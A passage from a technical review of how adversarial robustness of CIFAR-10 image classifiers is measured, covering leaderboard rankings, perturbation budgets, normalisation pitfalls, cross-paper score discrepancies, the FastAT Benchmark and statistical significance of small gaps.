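The third is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that most of a huge dataset adds little once the images closest to the test set are included. But choosing images this way uses the test set to design the training data, which the leaderboard's entrants did not do. The useful comparison is with the same number of images chosen at random, or chosen for similarity to a separate set of real images. One percent of 50 million images is still 500,000, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. In Wang et al.'s 400-epoch runs, a million generated images gave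 63.35%, against 63.84% with 20 million, although the batch size and mixing ratio differed. A small subset can evidently do well on a short schedule without being selected for similarity to the test set.

Generated images help more when they are closer to real ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images into ten groups, using a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus one group at a time. The most realistic group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the least realistic. Defenders of generated data can cite this as a legitimate effect of quality, since the sorting measured closeness to real images in general. But Pan and colleagues would expect the same result, because images closer to the real distribution are also closer to the test set.

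Testing the networks on other images would help separate the two explanations. Croce and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set in the same style, and CINIC-10, which draws on a different source. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated clearly with robust accuracy on both. This suggests the improvement is real, but their analysis predates the networks trained on 50 million or more images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, which shows that the benefit isn't limited to CIFAR-10. The dispute remains open because a generator trained on ImageNet could also produce close matches to ImageNet's test images.

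The evidence so far supports a limited version of the criticism. A score on CIFAR-10's test set probably overstates how well a network would do on photographs from elsewhere, and generated data may widen that gap, but the evidence doesn't show that the gains are an artefact. The dispute also matters less when two methods use the same generated images, because both have the same advantage, though one may make better use of it.

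### Why a rank does not measure a method

The networks ranked first and 67th on the RobustBench leaderboard were both trained with the TRADES loss. Zhang et al.'s 2019 network, in 67th place, has 53.08% robust accuracy. Bartoldson et al.'s 2024 network, in first place, used a slightly different β and reached 73.71%. The 20-point difference comes from a larger network, 300 million generated images, more computation and better settings, including weight averaging and a larger weight decay. A researcher who invents a better loss but trains a WRN-34-10 with it on CIFAR-10 alone will rank far below Bartoldson et al.'s network.

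Some entries can be compared more closely. The two WRN-28-10 networks ranked 9 and 10 were both trained with 20 million generated images. The one using a revised form of the KL term scores 67.73%, and the one using Wang et al.'s recipe scores 67.31%. The RaWRN-70-16 in fourth place changes the design of the WRN-70-16 in fifth and scores 0.38 points higher with the same number of generated images. Near the top, then, a new loss or block design adds less than half a point. Even these comparisons leave some doubt, because the leaderboard gives one figure per network and training schedules may differ.

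Even among WRN-34-10 entries that use no extra images, collected or generated, new methods explain only part of the 14-point rise since Mądry et al.'s network. Plain PGD-AT gained more than half of those points through better settings.

The ranking also doesn't account for clean accuracy. The sixth-place network, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The fifth-place network has 93.25% and 70.69%. Many users would prefer the sixth. Bunzel compared 96 of the listed networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The leaderboard doesn't show this difference because its only ordinary network is a WRN-28-10 at the bottom.

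None of this is a serious problem for someone who wants to download the most robust available network or test a new attack on strong defences, because the leaderboard ranks networks by their robustness to known attacks. When comparing techniques, however, readers must take into account factors such as network size and training compute, as Croce and colleagues write. A fair test of a method has to match the training images as well as the network and the schedule. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark bans extra data, so its comparisons take less compute and have fewer confounding factors. But as MART's reversal shows, the winning method may not keep its lead once more images are available.

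## What other budgets show about 8/255

The choice of budget can also change which of two methods looks better, since a network that beats another when the attacker may change each colour value by 8 steps can lose to it at 16. A coding mistake can reduce the actual budget from 8 steps to 2 without changing the budget stated in the paper. Results at other budgets also help determine whether an image altered by 8 steps still shows the same object.

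### 0.031 and whole colour steps

The original TRADES paper and several others use a budget of 0.031, or 7.905/255. Pang and colleagues reported TRADES results at both 0.031 and 8/255 for seven combinations of network and settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 to 0.84 points higher at 0.031 for six of the combinations and 0.32 points lower for the seventh. Across all seven, it averaged 0.27 points higher at 0.031.

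That is about what one would expect. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at several budgets. Its accuracy was 80.53% on clean images, 49.42% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 18.23% at 16/255, so it lost about 3.9 points per colour step both from 0 to 8/255 and from 8/255 to 16/255. At that rate, the 0.095 of a step between 0.031 and 8/255 is worth about 0.4 points. The larger gaps in Pang et al.'s pairs, and the one reversal, are probably ordinary variation between training runs. A reader can ignore the difference between the two budgets unless a paper claims a gain of half a point or less.

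The difference grows if the attacker has to save the altered image in whole colour steps, because a budget of 0.031 then allows changes of at most 7 steps. Losing almost a full step could weaken the attack by three or four points. Rounding to the nearest step instead would give a change of 8, slightly over the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the largest allowed change is exactly 8 steps, so rounding doesn't affect it.

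Rounding matters most for attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, because they stop just past the decision boundary. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, but that they couldn't ignore it for their own, much smaller perturbations. They round each value and, if this weakens the attack, repair it by changing one value at a time. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also found that rounding had almost no effect on large perturbations but sometimes moved images with very small ones back into the correct class. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down, to preserve more of the attack's effect.

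### Budgets applied to normalised images

A much larger error can arise when code normalises the images. Many training programs subtract the mean colour value μ from each value $x$ and divide by the standard deviation σ:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta x = \sigma\,\Delta z$$

On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.247 when colour values run from 0 to 1. If the attack code works on $z$ and limits its change to 8/255, the original colour value can change by only about 2/255, because 0.247 × 8 ≈ 2. The correct limit on $z$ is 8/255 divided by 0.247, or about 0.127. The lowest and highest valid colour values also need converting to the scale of $z$.

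Normalisation is harmless in itself, and Teymourian and colleagues are among those who use it, but it can make a value of ε ambiguous when the scale isn't given. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) normalises CIFAR-10 with standard deviations of about 0.20 and lists a PGD training budget of 0.02. That budget would be about 5 colour steps on the 0-to-1 scale, but about 1 step on the normalised scale.

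The mistake could raise a score more than most new training methods do. If Addepalli et al.'s TRADES network lost 3.9 points per 1/255 step from the start, an attack limited to 2/255 would leave it with about 73% accuracy. That would match the robust accuracy of the top network on RobustBench, and the paper would still report a budget of 8/255. If only the training attack had the error, the network would train at about 2/255 and do badly in a correct test, so the researchers would be more likely to notice.

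A tester can check for this by converting the attacked images back to colour values, subtracting the originals and looking at the largest change. Making normalisation the first layer of the network avoids the problem, because the attack then works on ordinary colour values.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots accuracy under an attack against the perturbation budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, drew such curves for eight CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation need only one run per image, because a tester can then count the images whose perturbation fits within each budget. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries.

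At 8/255, Dong and colleagues' TRADES network had 56.8% accuracy under an iterative attack much like PGD, and their PGD-AT network had 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). They concluded that a comparison at one budget can't fully show that one defence is better than another, and they urged researchers to report whole curves of accuracy against budget.

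Their example is not very worrying for users of 8/255, because a change of 38 steps is plainly visible and the curves head towards zero at large budgets. Addepalli and colleagues provide a closer call. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for three ResNet-18 networks, all trained for 110 epochs:

| Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.36% | 48.14% | 14.22% |
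| PGD-AT | 79.38% | 48.68% | 17.00% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 49.42% | 18.23% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy at a budget of zero. Friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack early, is five points more accurate than PGD-AT at zero and half a point less accurate at 8/255, so their accuracy curves must cross between those budgets. If both curves are straight lines, they cross at about 7/255. If the standard budget were 6/255, friendly adversarial training would probably have higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD-AT, and so wouldn't appear to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

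Models are harder to rank by a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget than by a single score. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reduces the curve to one number, the area under it between two budgets. This uses more of the data than accuracy at one budget does, but the choice of the two budgets could still change which model ranks first.

A weak attack can also show up in the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Every image in a small ball is also in a larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves in the 2021 paper do rise, so the attack at the larger budget must have missed adversarial examples that were available at a smaller one.

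### When training and test budgets differ

The budget in a headline score is usually the one used for testing. Authors can train at a different budget, and the effect depends heavily on the method. Addepalli and colleagues trained four methods at 8/255 and again at 16/255. One of them, AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), is combined with TRADES here and makes training harder by changing the network's weights as well as the images. The attack at 16/255 is GAMA, a 100-step gradient-based attack.

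| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
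| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |

Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 changes every method's rank when robustness is tested at 8/255. AWP drops from first to third, TRADES drops from second to last, and friendly adversarial training rises from last to first. PGD-AT gains 11 points of robust accuracy at 16/255 but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES gets worse in clean accuracy and in robust accuracy at both budgets, even though it was trained at 16/255.

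Addepalli and colleagues blame a conflict in the training data. At 16/255, an altered frog can start to look like a deer, but it is still labeled a frog. This may explain some of the lost clean accuracy, but it can't explain all of it, because PGD-AT training has the same conflict and still improves at 16/255.

Optimisation is another part of the problem. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training from random weights made little progress at large budgets. When they instead started from a network already trained at 8/255, five more epochs at the larger budget were enough. They tested a ResNet-50 under PGD with 200 steps:

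| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Under attack, the first network is 25 points more accurate than the third at 8/255 but 6 points less accurate at 16/255. The third is hardly a useful classifier, though, since it gets two thirds of unmodified images wrong. The second network is more accurate than the first at all three attack budgets, including the one the first was trained for, but its clean accuracy is 12 points lower.

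Addepalli and colleagues also raise the budget gradually. Above 12/255, their method alternates between two kinds of training step. One limits how far perturbations can move an image from the original on a measure of visual similarity. The other allows the network's prediction to shift partway towards the class that a strongly altered image resembles. A ResNet-18 trained with a fixed budget of 16/255 reached 71.64% clean accuracy and 47.59% against GAMA at 8/255. Raising the budget gradually gave 77.16% and 50.49%, and the full method gave 80.24% and 51.40%. Most of the gain at 8/255 therefore came from the gradual increase. Adding the two special steps mainly restored clean accuracy, and it lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 24.93% to 22.73%.

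The full method reached 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with a WRN-34-10. This is the highest score on RobustBench among networks of that size or smaller trained without extra images, although the method was designed for 16/255.

Some researchers change the training budget to make comparisons fairer. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) tuned each method until all had similar clean accuracy, which meant training the L-infinity baseline at 10/255. This prevents a method from ranking higher just by giving up more clean accuracy. But the resulting "adversarial training" row can't be used as the PGD-AT result at 8/255 in another paper's table.

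### How far apart the classes are

No network could be fully robust at 8/255 if two images with different labels were within 16/255 of each other, because both could be perturbed into the same image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked for this in CIFAR-10 by measuring the L-infinity distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 (about 54/255) among training images and 0.220 (about 56/255) between test and training images.

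A classifier can therefore be perfectly robust on the training images at 8/255. A training image changed by up to 8 steps is still within 8 steps of the original and at least 46 steps from any training image of another class, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image labels it correctly. This argument works for any budget below 27 steps, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. It fails at 32/255, where the closest two such images can both be changed into the same image.

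Yang and colleagues concluded that clean accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data, and that the tradeoff comes from current training methods. Their evidence supports this for training images, but a new test image may be 56 steps from every training image of another class and even further from those of its own. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. On MNIST, the smallest distance between classes is 0.737, more than twice the usual budget, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same kind of distance classified only 21.08% of test images correctly.

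Class separation is also a poor guide to the best training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training at less than a fifth of the budget based on class separation. On simple two-dimensional data, the best budget was about twice the one based on separation.

The distance between classes also varies by dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it is only 0.094, or 24 steps, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images. Addepalli and colleagues use 4/255 on SVHN because many of its images have low contrast, which makes small changes visible. For a similar reason, Teymourian and colleagues lower the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images. They keep 8/255 for their other datasets because earlier papers used it.

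### Perturbations that change the true class

Yang et al. measured distances between existing photographs. An attacker can create new images, and one that looks like another class may be much closer than 54 steps. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). If an altered 3 looks like a 5 to people, a network that still classifies it as a 3 is wrong, but the usual robustness test counts that classification as correct.

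In one study, 40 people labeled MNIST digits that had been altered within a fixed budget. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, this happened for 21% of the images altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One network with a proven accuracy of 87% at 0.4 matched the human labels on only 12% of the hand-altered images, because accuracy in the proof is measured against the original labels.

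Each image has a smallest change that would make people assign it a different class. A training budget below that size can leave the network too sensitive, and one above it forces wrong answers. Because the size differs from image to image, no single budget avoids both problems. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

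Their experiments don't cover CIFAR-10, but they cite others' work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Addepalli and colleagues place the transition lower. At 16/255, only some of their altered images look partly changed, and low-contrast images change first. They treat 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

### What people see at 8/255

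Bartoldson and colleagues tested that assumption on the top-ranked network on RobustBench. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified those altered images, and the three people then classified the originals. The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images.

The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle.

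Assuming people correctly classify every image that the network does, their estimated average accuracy on all 10,000 images is 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

These numbers are rough because they rely on a small and unusual sample, three researchers who knew the study's purpose, and on an unchecked assumption about the other 7,371 images. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack. Some of those may be hard for people too, in which case the perturbation doesn't account for all 727 invalid images.

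The result still conflicts with the idea that 8/255 never changes the class. This is probably because a perturbation's effect depends on the network. Against an ordinary network, an attack can succeed with changes that look like faint noise. Most such noise doesn't change a robust network's prediction, so the attacker also has to alter the features people use. Addepalli and colleagues describe the same pattern at larger budgets. As networks improve, more of their remaining errors at 8/255 should therefore be on images people would also get wrong.

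Invalid images matter little when comparing two networks that score around 50%. They matter more at the top of the ranking, where the leading entries differ by a point or two and about 7% of the test set may have no right answer after the attack. Deleting those images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, would help only partly, because an attack on another network would make different images invalid.

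### Certified training at 2/255 and 8/255

Work on certified training, which aims for networks whose robustness can be proved, commonly uses two CIFAR-10 budgets, 2/255 and 8/255. Its main score, certified accuracy, is a proved lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. At 8/255, a network with 35% certified accuracy could therefore be more robust than one with 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A fair comparison would attack both networks, since certifying both would favour one trained for certification.

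Results for different budgets aren't interchangeable either. The 2/255 ball lies inside the 8/255 ball, so a proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at 2/255 for the same image, but a proof at 2/255 doesn't cover larger changes. In their benchmark, Dong and colleagues attacked a certified network at 8/255, although it had been trained for 2/255. Its accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 48.3% for PGD-AT under the same attack. The two figures can be compared as attack results at 8/255, but they don't show which training method is better, because the certified network was trained for a quarter of that budget.

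## Scores for the same method across papers, and benchmarks that fix the settings

Four papers published between 2020 and 2026 trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Their results range from 44.28% to 50.49%, a spread of 6.21 points. In Pang et al.'s matched experiments, switching from PGD-AT to TRADES raised the score by at most 2.2 points. Copying a baseline from a different paper can therefore change its score by almost three times as much as switching between these two well-known methods.

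### PGD-AT in four papers

| Source | Network | Epochs | Learning rate | Checkpoint | Averaging | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | ResNet-18 | 110 | Drops at 100, 105 | Best PGD-10 | No | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| Pan and Yao | ResNet-18 | 100 | One smooth cycle | Best PGD-10, held-out images | No | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| Pan and Yao | ResNet-18 | 100 | One smooth cycle | Best PGD-10, held-out images | Yes | 82.36% | 50.49% |
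| Teymourian and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 30 | One linear cycle | – | – | 79.17% | 46.46% |
| Teymourian and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 30 | One linear cycle | – | – | 79.37% | 46.15% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 | Drops at 75, 90 | – | – | 85.04% | 44.28% |

A dash marks a setting missing from a paper's description of its training. Teymourian and colleagues give 30 epochs for their timing runs and presumably used the same number for the scores. All four groups used batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so weight decay, which had a large effect in Pang et al.'s experiments, can't explain any of the gaps.

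Both networks near 44% show the pattern of robust overfitting. They are two and a half to three points above Pang et al.'s network on clean images and about four points below it under AutoAttack. A late checkpoint could explain Gonçalves et al.'s result, but it explains Pan and Yao's less well, because they chose the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. Pan and Yao's learning rate rises and then falls gradually, while Pang et al. cut theirs abruptly. Rice et al. found that none of the gradual schedules they tried produced a best checkpoint as good as the one from an abrupt drop. The schedule is therefore a likely cause, but none of these papers tests it directly.

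Teymourian et al.'s ResNet-18 scores about three points lower than Pang et al.'s on clean images and about two points lower under AutoAttack. Stopping training early could lower clean accuracy, whereas overfitting wouldn't. But the short schedule may not be the whole explanation, because Wong et al. reached 82.46% clean accuracy with 40 epochs of PGD-7. Scores agree when the recipes are closer. Addepalli et al. also trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and got 48.68%, within 0.2 points of Pang et al.'s result.

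PGD scores are even harder to compare across papers. The two networks near 44% differ by only 0.05 points under AutoAttack but by 2.4 points under PGD-20, where Gonçalves and colleagues report 49.12% and Pan and Yao report 46.74%. Gonçalves and colleagues used a step size of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, and Pan and Yao don't state theirs, so part of the 2.4-point gap may come from differences in how the attack was run.

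### The gain from weight averaging

The largest gap in the table is between two rows from the same paper. Pan and Yao tested PGD-AT with and without a running average of the weights. They set τ to 0.9995, so the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. They ran the same comparison on two other datasets:

| Dataset | Clean, no averaging | Clean, averaging | AutoAttack, no averaging | AutoAttack, averaging |
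|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 82.36% | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 57.62% | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.37% | 48.07% | 17.04% | 19.77% |

Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2, 5.5 and 2.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points. It made training on CIFAR-10 about 1% longer.

The two results may also differ in label smoothing. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.4 to every method. The plain PGD-AT row must be an exception for averaging, but they don't say whether they also left out smoothing there. In Pang et al.'s tests, the same amount of smoothing changed an 18-layer network's robust accuracy by less than a point, so smoothing probably explains little of the gain.

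More importantly, the gain depends on how good the network was without averaging. Gowal et al. gained only 1.3 points from averaging on a WRN-28-10, although their average covered about a tenth as many updates. Pan and Yao's averaged network is only two points ahead of the one that Pang et al. trained without averaging. Averaging seems to have compensated for a weakness in this schedule as well as providing some gain of its own.

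The A3 module of Gonçalves and colleagues added three points to their ResNet-18. Averaging added twice as much to a network with nearly the same clean and robust accuracy, without changing its architecture. A3 might still help an averaged network, but the comparison with an unaveraged one can't show whether it does.

### Nine methods in two papers

NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) is a single-step method from 2021 whose reported scores vary far more than those of PGD-AT. It trains on the loss

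$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x) \rVert_*$$

where $f(x)$ holds the network's outputs for a whole batch, with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It measures the overall size of the matrix, so the penalty is small when the attack barely changes the outputs.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for NuAT and eight other methods that appear in both Pan and Yao and Teymourian et al. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds. The PGD-AT figure from Pan and Yao is the one with weight averaging, because they also averaged weights for the other methods. ZeroGrad is a version of FGSM training that ignores the smallest gradient values.

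| Method | Pan and Yao, ResNet-18 | Teymourian et al., ResNet-18 | Teymourian et al., PreActResNet-18 | Teymourian et al., SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.49% | 46.46% | 46.15% | 46.42% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 18.60% | 45.90% | 10.53% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 42.49% | 42.49% | 42.41% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 43.96% | 43.95% | 43.93% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 42.61% | 43.05% | 14.32% |
| "Free" training | 44.34% | 42.10% | 42.23% | 42.09% |
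| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 14.15% | 42.48% | 27.49% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 40.33% | 40.63% | 40.86% |

(The table leaves out AAER, another single-step method, because Teymourian et al.'s ResNet-18 figures for it are inconsistent. They list 33.03% on clean images and 43.96% under AutoAttack, but a network can't be more accurate under attack than without one.)

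NuAT is the best fast method in the first column and one of the worst in two of the others. Its 18.60% on ResNet-18 has a standard deviation of 19.21 points, which would be consistent with one run near 46% and two near 5%. On PreActResNet-18 the standard deviation is 0.09 points, so all three runs were close to 46%. The two networks differ only in the order of operations inside each block. That difference may affect an unstable method, but three runs on each network are too few to rule out chance. On SENet-18, the mean and standard deviation imply that no run scored above about 22%.

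PGD-10 partly hides these failures. NuAT's SENet-18 networks averaged 30.74% under PGD-10, three times their accuracy under AutoAttack, and 86.39% on clean images.

Pan and Yao average the weights and choose a checkpoint on held-out images, two safeguards that Teymourian and colleagues don't mention using. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* counts 11 CIFAR-10 runs in Pan and Yao's released training curves in which the unaveraged weights collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of these runs, and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. The checkpoint rule can then pick a robust network from before the collapse. These safeguards would explain why plain FGSM scores 37.28% in one paper and zero in the other, and they may also explain the gap for NuAT. ELLE's low average in the first column suggests that they don't protect every run.

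On CIFAR-100 the gap for NuAT is reversed. It scores 22.19% on ResNet-18 in Teymourian and colleagues and 14.41% in Pan and Yao, although every other fast method that both groups tested there scored higher in Pan and Yao's experiments. Teymourian and colleagues lowered NuAT's penalty weight, λ, from 4 to 1 on datasets with many classes because training otherwise collapsed. Pan and Yao don't give their λ in the text, but it was probably too large, which would explain their low score. In the weight-drift paper, a method with a similar penalty scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with a weight of 4 and 26.6% with a weight of 1.

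A method tested in both papers can help connect their results. Teymourian et al. report 43.97% for SORA on ResNet-18, and Pan and Yao report 49.99% for LIET, a 2025 single-step method that removes label information during training. The reported scores differ by six points, but SORA ties with N-FGSM in the first paper, and LIET beats N-FGSM by 2.2 points in the second. If the change of settings affects all three methods equally, LIET's lead over SORA is closer to two points. This is only a rough correction, because that assumption can fail badly, as it does for NuAT.

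### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove such differences. They reimplemented 19 fast training methods in one codebase and added the two versions of PGD-AT as references. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs, starts at a learning rate of 0.1, and may not use additional images, whether collected or generated. One configuration file holds the shared settings, and each method has a second file for its own.

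Pan and Yao run each method with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. They test with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and the constraint-relaxation attack, and also record training time and peak memory. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with averaging took 7,027 seconds. FGSM-RS-CS, the fastest method, took 1,824 seconds, about a quarter of that time, and reached 48.64% under AutoAttack, less than two points below PGD-AT with averaging.

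They conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, that depends on whether PGD-AT uses averaging. Under AutoAttack, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD-AT without averaging, one of them by only 0.01 points. None scores higher than PGD-AT with averaging, which is the fairer comparison because the fast methods also use averaging. The same holds on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 0.11 points, which is less than the 0.16-point standard deviation of averaged PGD-AT over its three runs.

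The choice of attack still changes the ranking, even with everything else fixed:

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Constraint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 49.93% |
| PGD-AT with averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 50.51% |

Even with a shared protocol, a benchmark still needs a strong attack. LIET leads averaged PGD-AT by 1.6 points under PGD-10 but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. Running PGD for 50 steps instead of 10 slightly increases LIET's lead. Five other fast methods also beat averaged PGD-AT under PGD-10, which therefore ranks seventh of 21 under that attack but first under AutoAttack.

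Pan and Yao also find that rankings are broadly similar across the three datasets. One exception is NuAT, which is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but comes last in their tables for the other two.

### How small a gap can mean something

The CIFAR-10 test set is a sample, and another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the standard error is

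$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

at 50% accuracy. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or roughly ±1 percentage point. With 1,000 test images, it would be ±3.1 points.

The interval for the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of 10,000 images is ±1.4 points. The seven best fast methods in the FastAT Benchmark have AutoAttack scores from 49.15% to 50.10% on CIFAR-10, so they would be indistinguishable by that standard.

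Networks trained by different methods are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compared which images networks trained by different methods still classify correctly under AutoAttack. Excluding collapsed networks, it found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. So if the test set happens to contain many hard images, two networks' scores both fall, and the difference between them changes much less.

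A paired test uses this by counting only the images on which two networks disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the first network gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b - c)/n$. If $b$ and $c$ are not far apart, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}.$$

Suppose that, of the 10,000 images, 500 are classified correctly only by the first network and 400 only by the second. The first network's lead is one percentage point, with a 95% interval of about ±0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under the calculation for separate test sets, the same lead would be indistinguishable from noise. The paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs the result for every image, so a reader can't do it from a table of accuracies. Authors would have to publish the list of images that each network classified correctly under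 attack.

A paired test compares two trained networks. To compare training methods, researchers also need several runs of each, because each seed produces a different network. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD-AT and LIET each have a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three AutoAttack results. PGD-AT leads LIET by 0.50 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.34 by the usual calculation for small samples. That is evidence of a real difference on these images, but NuAT's 0.11-point lead over LIET could easily be chance. At this level of variation, distinguishing a gap of 0.2 points from chance would take about six runs of each method.

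Even these intervals need some caution. Twenty-one methods make 210 pairs, so about ten pairs would look different at the 95% level even if all the methods performed equally well. Every run also uses the same test set, so we can't tell from repeated runs how the methods would compare on other images. Running more seeds won't remove the effect of different settings either, which changed PGD-AT's score by up to six points.

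### Objections to fixed settings

Pan and Yao argue that averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage, because every method gets both. But averaging helps a method whose weights collapse partway through training much more than one that never collapses. Without averaging, plain FGSM would probably score zero instead of 37.28%, and other unstable methods could also move in the ranking. The ranking therefore holds for methods trained with averaging, which is reasonable because averaging takes little extra computation, but it doesn't show which methods are stable on their own.

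Method-specific settings raise a similar problem, as NuAT's λ does on CIFAR-100. One answer is to tune every method for every dataset, but Teymourian and colleagues object that a method that needs many trial runs is no longer fast. They report tuning many of the competing methods for at least as long as they tuned SORA. However, they searched for settings only on PreActResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, and ran SORA on the other residual networks and SENet-18 without adjustment. NuAT did well on PreActResNet-18 but scored only 7.13% on WRN-28-10, so the lack of tuning on other networks can't explain all its failures.

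Copied baselines can also make comparisons unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* takes all its competitors' scores from the FastAT Benchmark instead of retraining those methods. This is much safer than copying scores from a paper with other settings. For example, a new method trained under the benchmark's protocol could score 50% and appear to beat PGD-AT by almost six points if it were compared with the 44.28% from Gonçalves et al.

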